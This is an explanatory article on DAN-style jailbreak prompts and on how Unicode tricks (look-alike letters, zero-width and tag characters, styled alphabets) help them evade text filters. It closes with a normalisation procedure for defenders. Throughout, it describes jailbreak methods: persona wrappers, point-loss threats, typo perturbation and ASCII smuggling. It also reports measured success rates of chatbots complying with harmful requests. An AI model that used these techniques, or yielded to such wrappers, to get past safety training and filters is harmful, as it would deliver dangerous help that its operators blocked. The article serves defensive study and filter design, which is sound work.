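# Unicode-obfuscated DAN-style jailbreak prompts: how they slip past text filters and how they are detected

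## DAN-style jailbreaks, text filters and Unicode

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT uses such a model to reply to the text a user types, which is called the prompt. Developers train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the chatbot answer such a request anyway. One of the oldest and best-known families of jailbreaks asks the chatbot to play a character who is not bound by the chatbot's rules. The original character was called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", and prompts that use the same approach are called DAN-style prompts.

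Companies that run chatbots also use text filters, which are checks that read a prompt or an answer and allow, flag or block it. DAN-style prompts circulate on the web as ready-made text, so a filter can catch many of them by their wording alone. Some users respond by rewriting the prompt with unusual characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of nearly every script in use. The new text looks the same or nearly the same to a person, but it doesn't match the original in a filter that compares characters by number. The chatbot behind the filter may still interpret it correctly.

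Such a disguise does harm only when a filter miss is followed by a harmful completion. A filter miss is an unsafe prompt that the filter labels safe, whatever the chatbot then does. A harmful completion is an answer in which the chatbot does what the jailbreak asked. Most of the success rates below count harmful completions on a chatbot with no separate filter in front of it, so they don't measure how well a filter would have done.

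### The origin of DAN

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, someone had posted a very long prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT, in ordinary English, to role-play as DAN.

The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the fullest account of who wrote the DAN prompt, credits a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, and posted as "walkerspider". His December 2022 post, "DAN is my new friend", rose to the top of a forum about ChatGPT. Walker had taken the idea from other users, who were showing one another how to make the chatbot act like a computer terminal or argue about politics in the voice of a teenager. He told the Post that he wanted to see whether he could get around the chatbot's restrictions and to show that they were not so strict.

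Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked. ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, and reminders to stay in character had no effect. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes they had found. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, though its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the paper in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. The suspicion is plausible, but it was based only on the responses users saw. ChatGPT's output is partly random, so the same prompt can work once and fail the next time even if OpenAI has changed nothing.

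Users rewrote the prompt until it worked again and numbered the versions DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Walker said that at some point asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. In response, a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 in February 2023. It added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost some whenever it slipped out of the role, and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users couldn't carry out this threat, but SessionGloomy and many others wrote that ChatGPT returned to the role to keep its points.

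Reporters at CNBC (2023) tested DAN and judged that it worked "sporadically at best", and they found similar reports on Reddit. As DAN, ChatGPT answered a question about Donald Trump that it declined to answer as ChatGPT, and it wrote a violent haiku. It refused when the reporters asked for more violence, and after a few questions it returned to its usual behaviour. DAN was therefore unreliable even in its best-known month, and the screenshots that made it famous were presumably a selection of the times it worked.

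### What DAN-style prompts have in common

The versions differ in wording and length but follow the same plan. The user gives the chatbot a named character with a description, claims that the chatbot's rules do not apply to the character, and presses the chatbot to stay in the role with reminders, a score or a threat. Many versions also specify the format of the answer, such as a label with the character's name at the start of each reply, or an ordinary reply and an in-character reply side by side. Later versions add other devices, such as a pretend technical mode with special privileges or an order to invent an answer when the chatbot has none.

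A DAN-style prompt is a wrapper that usually contains no harmful question. The user adds the question afterwards, so one wrapper can be reused for thousands of different questions. A filter that checks only for dangerous topics may find nothing to flag in the wrapper, but a filter that detects the wrapper itself can block the prompt whatever the question is.

### Why role-play could work

The most influential explanation, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), starts with how developers train chatbots. A chatbot learns to predict text from a huge body of writing (pretraining), then to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests. These training goals can conflict, a weakness Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. A jailbreak that exploits this weakness forces the model to choose between an answer that its safety training forbids and a reply that pretraining and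 instruction training make very unlikely.

According to Wei and colleagues, DAN exploits both of those other goals. The prompt contains many instructions for playing the character, and the chatbot's training rewards it for following instructions. The prompt also tells the chatbot to open its replies with the character's label, which takes advantage of pretraining. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Refusals usually come at the beginning, so once an answer has opened in the voice of a character who refuses nothing, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

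To test the idea, the researchers built simple attacks that each used a single device. One prompt required the answer to begin with an enthusiastic acceptance, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, went on to give harmful information. The effect disappeared when they replaced that opening with "Hello!". Another prompt set rules that excluded the usual phrases of a refusal. When the researchers reversed the rules so that the model was free to apologise, it produced no forbidden answer to any request in their set. Both comparisons change one ingredient and keep the rest of the attack nearly constant, so they are decent evidence that the content of the instructions matters, not just their length or oddity. However, this evidence covers only these small attacks, and the explanation of DAN applies the same reasoning to a prompt that does many things at once.

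The competing-objectives account also fits what Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post about the death threat in DAN 5.0. He said the model was predicting the most probable next word, and a plausible reply to a death threat is to act afraid and comply. The model can produce that reply without feeling fear because its training text contains many examples of threatened people giving in.

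*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) presents competing objectives as one half of a prominent hypothesis about why safeguards fail, but adds that the specific reasons are still poorly understood. The other half is mismatched generalisation, the idea that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can read. Mismatched generalisation applies more directly to odd characters than to role-play. A disguised DAN-style prompt can exploit both weaknesses.

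Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not resolve competing objectives, because the problem lies in what training optimises rather than in a lack of capability. The later history of DAN suggests that developers can still train a model to resist a particular well-known trick, even if the underlying conflict remains.

### How jailbreak prompts circulate

By the spring of 2023, people were collecting jailbreaks. Fortune (2023) described a small but growing community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors, and a website, Jailbreak Chat, that featured their prompts. One prompt had the chatbot play an evil confidant before the user asked how to pick a lock.

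Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest study of this traffic, *Do Anything Now*, whose title uses DAN's name for jailbreaking in general. They collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreak prompts. For most sources they relied on user or website tags, then reviewed the extracted text by hand. As a check, three people independently labelled 200 ordinary and 200 jailbreak prompts and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is full agreement).

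Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days. One of them, a Discord user, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and adapted them as new models came out.

Shen and colleagues' method of sorting the prompts is more informative for filter builders than the number of prompts. They compared every pair of jailbreak prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs whose similarity on this measure exceeded 0.5, then used an algorithm that finds clusters in networks to divide the prompts into 131 groups, which they call communities. The method ignores meaning and works only because people copy each other's text and change it a little, so the recognisable families it produced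 are evidence of how much copying went on.

More than 90% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts each. On average, these lasted 42 days and came from about two accounts. Eleven communities were larger, and on average 24 accounts spread each of them across seven sources over 208 days. The earliest and most widespread of the eleven contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Its oldest prompt in the data dates from 8 January 2023, some weeks after Walker's post. The prompts collected from the main ChatGPT forum start only in February 2023, so the January date reflects the limits of the collection rather than when DAN first appeared. The newest prompt dates from October 2023, and the researchers suspect that repeated patching by OpenAI and others had made the text useless by then.

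Jailbreak prompts were also long, averaging 555 tokens (the units, often words or parts of words, into which a model splits text), one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Prompts in the basic DAN community averaged 426 tokens, and those in a more elaborate family built around a supposed "developer mode" averaged 934.

The researchers also turned each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar content lie close together, and plotted the results. Most jailbreak prompts landed among ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. This makes filtering harder, because many people ask a chatbot to be a dungeon master or a detective for innocent reasons, and a filter that flagged all role-play would flag their prompts too.

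### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues then tested how well the prompts worked. They took five prompts from each of the eleven large communities and combined them with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. Repeating each combination five times gave 107,250 samples. They ran these on six models of the period and counted an attempt as a success if the response answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the subject.

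On GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, the average success rate was 0.685, and the best single prompt reached 0.998. These figures are out of date, and they need to be compared with the rate for the same questions without any jailbreak. That rate was already 0.410, because the list included topics such as legal opinions and political lobbying, on which the model mostly answered anyway. For lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered the rate slightly, from 0.967 to 0.896, since some of the characters were so narrow that the chatbot declined the request as out of role. Topics that the model usually refused are more informative. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 0.053 without a jailbreak to 0.517 on average with one, and to 1.000 with the best prompt.

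The average success rate fell from 0.671 on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 0.103 on the version of 6 November, when 39 of the 55 prompts scored below 0.1. The researchers then put harmless questions such as "What is 1 + 1?" inside the failed prompts, and the model still refused. The refusals were evidently triggered by the jailbreak text rather than the question. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts, but outsiders could not tell whether it was a separate filter or a change in the model's training.

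They also tried to get around the safeguard. Random typos in one word out of ten raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 0.477 to 0.857, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten attempts to do better than with the unaltered text. The safeguard therefore depended, at least in part, on spelling. This could mean that OpenAI was matching strings, but a trained classifier can also be sensitive to spelling. In either case, anyone with an outdated DAN prompt had good reason to alter its characters rather than its content.

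### DAN on later models

The best recent measurement is in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), which tested 19 known attacks, including DAN, against six models. Luo and Han allowed five queries for each of 100 harmful goals from a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded on a goal if any query drew a completion that a separate model judged harmful. As a baseline, they also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, under the same rules.

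| Model | Plain request | DAN prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 33% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 57% |
| Vicuna | 58% | 95% |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the most advanced of the six models, the DAN prompt succeeded less often than asking directly. Luo and Han think that developers have trained these models against fixed personas, so the DAN wrapper now makes them more likely to refuse. The prompt still worked on the open-weight models, more than tripling the success rate on Llama 3 and raising it by over half on Vicuna. Operators who build services on older open models therefore need a filter more than operators of newer commercial models, for whom DAN prompts may be only a minor problem.

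None of the six was a leading model when the study appeared in September 2026. Luo and Han left out the most advanced proprietary models partly because attacks in general had success rates near zero in pilot runs, and partly because of cost and the risk that providers may tighten filters on accounts that keep breaking the rules. No full published test of the old DAN prompts on the flagship models of autumn 2026 appears to exist. Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt*, a pilot study on an independent blog, reported no successes in five attempts on Llama 3.2 and three in five on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With only five attempts per model, the study shows little beyond the fact that the prompts can still work on at least one model.

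Other jailbreaks still work even though DAN has declined. Luo and Han dropped personas from the rest of their study because they had become so weak, but two attacks that hide the request inside another task succeeded on more than 90% of the goals on GPT-4o, using 36 queries for each goal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between the most and the least secure. For two of the four, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many requests) for less than an estimated $14,000. A jailbreak prompt copied from a Reddit thread, by contrast, is free, which is why such prompts are so common and why it makes sense to spend little on stopping them.

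### Where a text filter sits and what it looks for

A filter can sit before the chatbot, after it, or in both places. Luo and Han call a filter in front an input guard and one behind an output guard. An input guard reads the prompt and can block it before the chatbot starts work, but it has to predict the answer from the prompt. An output guard usually reads the prompt and the answer together, so it can check whether the answer is actually harmful. However, the chatbot must generate the answer first, and the user often can't see it until the check is complete.

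Shen and colleagues tested one filter for each arrangement, all on GPT-3.5 in 2023. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 0.685 without these filters. OpenAI's moderation service, which checked the answers, lowered it by 0.091. The moderation model of OpenChatKit, an open-source chatbot project, checked both question and answer and lowered it by 0.030. NeMo-Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, used a language model to check the question and lowered it by 0.019. Against the most effective prompt, OpenAI's service cut the rate by 0.431. The filters also differed in their training and in what they counted as a violation, so their position may not explain the differences in results. All three are now old products. The researchers attributed the weak results to the training data, because a classifier recognises the kinds of harm it was trained on, and an answer can be harmful without containing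 any openly offensive sentence.

A pattern filter checks text for listed words or for matches to regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe sets of strings. If an operator wants to block talk of pianos, the word-list entry "piano" catches that word, and the regular expression "pianos?" catches both the singular and the plural. Such a filter is fast, takes little compute, and always gives the same result for the same text, and the operator can see which entry caused a block. But it doesn't take meaning into account, so it lets "a large instrument with 88 keys" through and blocks "There is no piano here".

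A guardrail classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot, that labels text as safe or unsafe. It is trained on many examples of both and gives new text a label or a score. If it gives a score, the operator chooses the threshold above which to block. The guard models that Luo and Han tested range from 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 20 billion, so a classifier can be a small addition to the chatbot or larger than the chatbot itself. A classifier can catch a reworded request that no list covers, and some are trained on examples of jailbreaks in particular. But its errors are harder to predict than a list's, and the operator usually cannot tell which word led to a decision.

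### Why copied prompts invite disguise

Copied prompts are nearly ideal targets for a pattern filter. A DAN-style prompt is hundreds of words long and people share it with only small edits, so a distinctive phrase from it will appear in most copies and in hardly any other text. The prompts are also public, so defenders can read them on the same forums as attackers. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post a prompt elsewhere, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

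A phrase list can never be complete. The many tiny communities in the study contain prompts that hardly anyone shares, and three of these still had success rates above 0.8 on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, after most of the famous ones had failed. A phrase list can also block harmless text. The Washington Post printed the opening of Walker's prompt, so a filter that blocks that opening will also block a student who pastes in the article and asks for a summary. The share of harmless texts that a filter flags, called its false-positive rate, should be low but not zero when the listed phrases are long and specific.

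An attacker whose prompt keeps getting blocked by a filter can write a new one or disguise the old one. Writing a jailbreak that works takes trial and error, while a disguise keeps the persona, the claim about the rules and the pressure, and changes only the text characters. A disguise helps when the filter is the main obstacle, but it doesn't necessarily make the chatbot more likely to comply. If the model already refuses the plain version, as GPT-4o did in Luo and Han's test, getting the text past an input guard does not by itself help the attacker.

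### Code points, shapes and tokens

One word can be different text to different programs. A computer stores text as a row of numbers, one for each character, rather than as the shapes of the letters. Unicode assigns these numbers, called code points, which are usually written in base 16 after "U+". The word "piano" is U+0070, U+0069, U+0061, U+006E, U+006F.

The shapes of the letters matter only when a program displays the word. The program looks up each code point in a font and draws the shape it finds there, and different code points can have the same shape. Unicode encodes scripts separately, so the Latin small letter "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic small letter "a", used in Russian, is U+0430. The two look identical in most fonts. Unicode calls such look-alike characters confusables. If someone types "piano" with the Cyrillic letter in the middle, a reader sees the same word, but it no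 longer matches "piano" in a simple word list because the third code point is different.

Some code points are normally invisible. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks where a line may break, which is useful in scripts such as Thai that put no spaces between words. Inserted into "piano", it would add a sixth code point, but the screen would still show five letters. Such invisible characters and the Cyrillic alphabet have legitimate uses, so a filter that banned them would block people writing ordinary text in their own language.

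A chatbot processes text as tokens rather than as shapes or, usually, single code points. A component called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has entries for sequences that are frequent in a large body of text. "Piano" is a common English word, so many tokenisers have a single token for it. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a", the sequence is so rare that it has no entry, and the tokeniser uses smaller pieces, perhaps "pi", the Cyrillic letter by itself, and "no". Many tokenisers can go down to single bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, the Latin "a" takes up one byte and the Cyrillic "а" takes up two. Because any character can be split into bytes, a model with such a tokeniser can process any character, including those that hardly ever appeared in its training data.

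A guardrail classifier also has a tokeniser, which may differ from the chatbot's. A word that a person reads as "piano" can therefore reach the word list as five numbers, one of them wrong, and be split into different fragments by the classifier and the chatbot.

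## Why a filter misses text that a model can still read

A word list, a human moderator, a guardrail classifier and a chatbot each receive the same prompt in a different form. Obfuscation works when the version the filter checks no longer resembles the forbidden text, but the version the chatbot reads still carries its meaning.

### One sentence in four forms

A pattern filter that forbids the word "piano" searches the text for that word's five code points in a row, so changing one of them or inserting another between them prevents a match. Many operators set the filter to ignore capitals, so it also catches "PIANO", but it still misses the word if one letter is replaced with a Cyrillic one.

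A moderator who later reads the log recognizes the forbidden word by the shapes of its letters, and may well suspect a mistake in the word list because the filter allowed the message. If she searches the log for "piano", a simple search tool will also miss the message, because it compares code points, as the filter does.

A guardrail classifier converts each token into numbers learned in training and computes a score from all of them. It receives an altered word as fragments that were rare or absent in its training text. Because the classifier doesn't require an exact match, the score shifts gradually as more words are altered, and it may fall below the operator's threshold. One altered word among five hundred may barely change the score, but a DAN-style prompt with unusual characters throughout leaves the classifier few familiar tokens.

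The chatbot also reads text as tokens, but often not the same ones as the classifier. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 existing tokenisers and found that they divide even ordinary words differently. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into three pieces, while that of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, splits it into four. The tokeniser of mBERT, an older multilingual model, replaces the whole word with a marker for unknown text. Every unknown word gets the same marker, so a model using this tokeniser can only guess the word from its context. A chatbot with GPT-4o's tokeniser could therefore receive a word that is missing from the input of a classifier with mBERT's.

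Some tokenisers also rewrite text before splitting it into tokens. The tokeniser for XGLM, another multilingual model, first applies NFKC, a Unicode normalisation form that replaces styled letters with ordinary ones. XGLM therefore receives "piano" in decorative letters as plain "piano", while a tokeniser without this step splits the decorated word into fragments.

These differences also limit the attacker. The disguise has to change the text enough to alter the filter's result while keeping it understandable to the chatbot. If the chatbot can't understand the prompt either, the prompt passes the filter but doesn't produce a harmful completion. A 2025 test of six guardrails found many filter misses after character changes, but it did not show harmful completions.

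### What the unusual characters are for

All the characters that can disrupt a filter have legitimate uses, which determine how often they appear in harmless text. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode Standard, also publishes a technical standard on security, with sections on look-alike characters, mixed-script text, and the contexts in which invisible joining characters are acceptable.

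Unicode gives look-alike characters from different scripts their own code points because software has to treat them differently. The Greek capital rho looks like a Latin P, for example, but its lowercase form is ρ and it sorts among the Greek letters. The Unicode Consortium's table of confusables covers about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a developer's blog post by paultendo. The post gives the example of someone who registers the username "admin" with a Cyrillic letter to impersonate an administrator. Replacing a letter with a look-alike changes the code points and usually the tokens, without a person noticing.

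Unicode has separate bold, italic and script alphabets because mathematics uses style to distinguish symbols. A bold v can stand for a velocity, for example, and an italic v for a speed. Unicode also has circled letters, and full-width letters that line up with Chinese and Japanese characters. Many people use these variants as decoration on websites that offer no bold type, and readers seldom have trouble with them. The variants prevent a pattern filter from matching the text and often produce rare tokens, but NFKC can convert them back to ordinary letters because the Unicode standard records which letter each one corresponds to.

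Many invisible characters control how letters join or where a line may break. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to keep a suffix from joining the letters before it, and the zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one picture of a family. The soft hyphen marks where a long word may be divided, and the word joiner prevents a break. Microsoft (2021) reported a steady rise in the use of the soft hyphen and word joiner in email, but noted that such characters are "not inherently malicious". Inserting an invisible character into a word stops it from matching the original when a filter compares code points, and usually changes its tokens, but in most cases the reader sees no difference.

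A combining mark, such as an accent, attaches to the character before it. Unicode offers two ways to write the é in "café": a single code point, or a plain e followed by a combining accent. The two look the same, so a pattern filter that lists only one can miss the other, even when nobody intended a disguise. Persian has optional vowel marks that most writers leave out, so a word can have several correct spellings. Combining marks change the text's code points and tokens, and many marks on one letter can also make the text hard for a person to read.

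Direction controls are necessary because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, while numbers and English names inside them run from left to right. Software follows rules to work out the display order, but these sometimes misplace a bracket or a phone number, which writers can correct with an invisible control. The order on the screen can therefore differ from the order in memory. Filters, classifiers and chatbots normally work from the stored order, so a moderator may approve a sentence that reads differently from the text these programs received. A control in the middle of a word also breaks a pattern filter's match, as any other extra code point would.

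Variation selectors are code points that set the form of the character before them. One gives a heart symbol its coloured emoji form, another gives it its plain text form, and others set the version of a Chinese character used in a Japanese family's name. If the font has no alternative form, the selector changes nothing on screen, but it still adds a code point to the text, which can defeat a pattern filter and change the tokens.

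Tag characters are an invisible copy of the basic letters, digits and punctuation marks. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text, but they are now used mainly in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. Someone can use them to write whole sentences that a person doesn't see but a model receives, a technique known as ASCII smuggling. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that five models rarely acted on invisible text unaided, but did so more often when they could run code. A single tag character inside a visible word splits it for the pattern filter and the tokenisers, while the reader still sees the whole word.

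### How a model can recover the word

The usual explanation for why chatbots can read odd spelling is that they were trained on web text, which contains typing errors, scanning errors, decorative letters and words in mixed alphabets, often next to correct versions of the same words. Context also helps, since few words could replace a damaged "piano" in a sentence about pedals, black and white keys and a concert hall. Both explanations are plausible, but developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't trace a particular ability to particular texts.

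*Unnatural Error Correction (2023)* reported that GPT-4 could restore sentences and answer questions even when all the letters in every word were scrambled, which drastically changed the tokens. Other models of the time did much worse.

*Word Form Matters (2025)* compared a model's internal representation of a scrambled word with that of the original, layer by layer. The two became almost identical in meaning when the scrambling was light, but with heavier scrambling the models devoted more of their attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input, to the word's form. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness (2026)* examined words that reached the model as single characters instead of their usual tokens. The models rebuilt the whole words in their hidden states, the numbers they compute between input and output, and used the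 rebuilt words in later steps.

These experiments show that a model can recover a word from unfamiliar pieces, but the pieces were mostly ordinary letters, reordered or divided in unusual ways. *TokSuite* tested unusual characters directly. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters, identical except for their tokenisers, and asked them easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, along with versions altered by native speakers. Look-alike characters in the English questions reduced accuracy by an average of 11% of its original value, and styled letters reduced it by 53%. Most questions had four options, so guessing alone would get about a quarter right, and a 53% drop means that the models could not understand much of the styled text. XGLM's tokeniser, which includes an NFKC step, limited the drop on styled text to 11%.

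A larger model therefore recovers only some of the text that a smaller one misses. Altıntaş and colleagues trained one design at three sizes, from 300 million to 7 billion parameters. On a mixed set of English errors, including look-alike characters, typos and scanning errors, the loss in multiple-choice accuracy fell from 20% in the smallest model to 9% in the largest. On styled text, it stayed at nearly 60% at all three sizes. Twenty existing models, most of them trained for far longer, still lost 46% on average. The researchers concluded that the choice of tokeniser matters more than size. However, their models are small compared with the leading commercial chatbots, and multiple-choice accuracy does not measure whether a filter flags a prompt or a chatbot follows it.

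A guardrail classifier may be worse at reading obfuscated text than the chatbot it protects. It is often much smaller, since an operator has to run it on every message, and its training examples may consist mostly of normally spelled text. It may also learn to separate those safe and unsafe examples without learning to repair damaged words. For reasons like these, Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. They supported this by comparing GPT-4, which could follow requests in a standard text encoding, with GPT-3.5, which mostly failed to understand them. That failure made GPT-3.5 safer on those requests, but a filter with the same limitation would let them through because it could not recognise what they asked for.

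This is a good reason not to put a weak filter in front of a strong chatbot, but the comparison did not include a guardrail classifier. Some classifiers are large models, and a small one with a suitable tokeniser can handle styled text better than a larger one without it. Size alone doesn't show whether the filter or the chatbot will handle altered text better, so an operator has to test them together.

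### Why safety training may not cover unusual spellings

A chatbot may understand a disguised request and still not refuse it. Wei and colleagues explain this with mismatched generalisation, the second half of their hypothesis. Safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining, so a model can learn to understand a form of writing in which it was never trained to refuse. When a harmful request arrives in that form, the model understands it, but the refusal training may not carry over.

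The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, which answered one when the requests were in plain English and 11 when they were in the standard encoding. That fits the hypothesis well. But when they replaced letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, GPT-4 answered three and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none, so refusal training evidently carried over to this milder change in most cases. Unicode look-alikes resemble the milder change in appearance but can produce much rarer tokens, so the result doesn't settle how a model will respond to them.

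Wei and colleagues thought that safety training probably contained nothing as unnatural as the encoded requests, and that this could plausibly explain why the model didn't refuse them. They could confirm this only indirectly because they had no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data. Other explanations would also fit the model's answers. For example, the model may recognise the request only after it has begun to comply.

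More recent work supports this idea. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment (2026)* reports evidence of mismatched generalisation, based on experiments with attacks that combine several techniques. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks? (2026)* trained models to imitate safe and unsafe teachers in two settings, flying a simulated quadcopter and managing customer records. The models learned both kinds of behaviour about equally well on the training tasks, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. Neither setting involved spelling, so these results support the idea only by analogy.

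A larger model does not necessarily close the gap, because a model that understands more forms of writing also needs safety training on more forms. GPT-4 was more exposed than GPT-3.5 to encoded requests for this reason. Developers can add disguised requests to the model's safety data, and they need to do the same for a guardrail classifier, which may also have learned what unsafe text looks like mainly from ordinary spelling. The experiments described here did not test whether unusual characters make a DAN-style prompt work again on a model that has learned to refuse the plain version.

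### Invisible characters in phishing email

The weakness of keyword filters doesn't depend on any theory of training. In 2026, senders of spam and phishing email tried to exploit it on a large scale. They wanted people to read their messages and were not trying to jailbreak a chatbot. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers found the campaign while looking for something else.

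Researchers wrote a detection rule for emails that hide instructions to AI assistants in tag characters. The first version matched any email with a tag character, including legitimate messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded those emoji, most of the remaining matches came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing or forwarding such messages. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

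The researchers found no hidden instructions in a sample of the emails. The emails offered business loans and credit lines, and the senders inserted an invisible tag character into words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but an exact search for "funding" would not find it. Microsoft thinks the senders cared more about fooling trained classifiers than word lists, but this is an inference.

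The campaign ran on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends, which is typical of scheduled bulk mailing. In the first phase it produced between 1 million and 2.37 million flagged messages per weekday, peaking on 26 February. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%. Heavy use of tag characters ended after 15 May, though smaller numbers of messages continued into mid-June.

Most of the messages came from a cluster of roughly 150 finance-themed sender domains. On 9 February alone, Microsoft counted 148, the busiest of which sent 30,442 messages. The senders built the names of the top 20 from just 28 words, including "capital", "boost" and "guardian". Over the whole period they used hundreds of such disposable domains, which produced about 96% of the flagged volume. They sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation made the messages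 harder to distinguish from ordinary advertising. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its checks produce the same result with or without invisible characters and flag heavy use of them as suspicious.

The security company Fortra had identified the wider campaign about a year before Microsoft's report, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*. The campaign began without tag characters and continued after the senders stopped using them.

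The senders thought the trick was worth using millions of times, but the case doesn't show how often it worked. Microsoft defences that did not depend on detecting tag characters, such as sender reputation, link checks and trained spam classifiers, flagged over 99% of the messages. Microsoft gives no figure for how many messages a keyword filter alone would have missed, or for how much the trick affected trained classifiers.

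Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match" by removing or replacing invisible characters before any keyword rule runs. It recommends doing the same before an AI assistant receives an email, and treating tag characters as a strong warning sign except in known legitimate uses such as the three flags. Microsoft's mail filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the text from it, so it can check the text the recipient sees. Other products handle tag characters differently, so Microsoft tells defenders to test their own.

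A chatbot operator can follow most of this advice directly, but the warning sign needs more care. An alarm for tag characters will seldom go off by mistake because they are so rare in ordinary mail, but an alarm for every zero-width character would flag a lot of correctly written Persian.

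## Normalising the text before it is filtered

Microsoft's advice to normalise text before matching it leaves open which steps to take and in what order. Normalisation means rewriting text so that different encodings of the same content become one. The program that does this, called a sanitiser, needs several steps, because no single operation repairs invisible characters, styled letters and look-alikes together. A sensible order is:

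1. Keep a copy of the raw text.
2. Decode the text into code points.
3. Remove or mark the invisible characters.
4. Apply NFKC, which replaces styled letters with ordinary ones.
5. Apply look-alike mapping, which replaces look-alike characters with the letters they imitate.
6. Fold case, so that capitals and small letters count as the same.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the text stops changing.
8. Run the filter on the result.

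### One word through the procedure

Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot and wants every message about refunds to go to a member of staff. Its pattern filter matches only the exact code points of "refund" in lowercase. A message begins with "Refund", but the "e" is Cyrillic, the "f" is full-width, and a zero-width space separates the "u" from the "n". On most screens, only the slightly wide "f" looks odd.

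| After this step | What remains unusual | Code points | Does the filter match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Zero-width space, full-width "f", Cyrillic "e", capital | 7 | No |
| Removing invisible characters | Full-width "f", Cyrillic "e", capital | 6 | No |
| NFKC | Cyrillic "e", capital | 6 | No |
| Look-alike mapping | Capital | 6 | No |
| Case folding | Nothing | 6 | Yes |
| Second pass | Nothing | 6 | Yes |

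If the shop skipped any of the four repairs, the filter would miss the word. A filter that already ignores capitals would match one step earlier.

### What each step repairs and leaves

Normalisation loses information. Once a full-width "f" is converted to an ordinary "f", nobody can tell from the normalised text which one the user typed. The operator therefore needs to keep the raw text for logs, complaints and finding mistakes in the sanitiser. A large difference between the raw and normalised versions is also a warning sign.

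Text reaches a server as bytes, and the sanitiser has to decode them in the same way as the application behind it. In UTF-8, the altered "Refund" takes up 12 bytes, which decode to seven code points. Some text has a second layer of encoding. For example, a web address can contain a zero-width space as "%E2%80%8B", which is nine ordinary characters that the later steps don't change. If the application converts them into the invisible character after the check, the chatbot receives different text from what the filter checked. The sanitiser should undo exactly the layers that the application undoes, so it doesn't decode a request in a text encoding like the one Wei and colleagues used.

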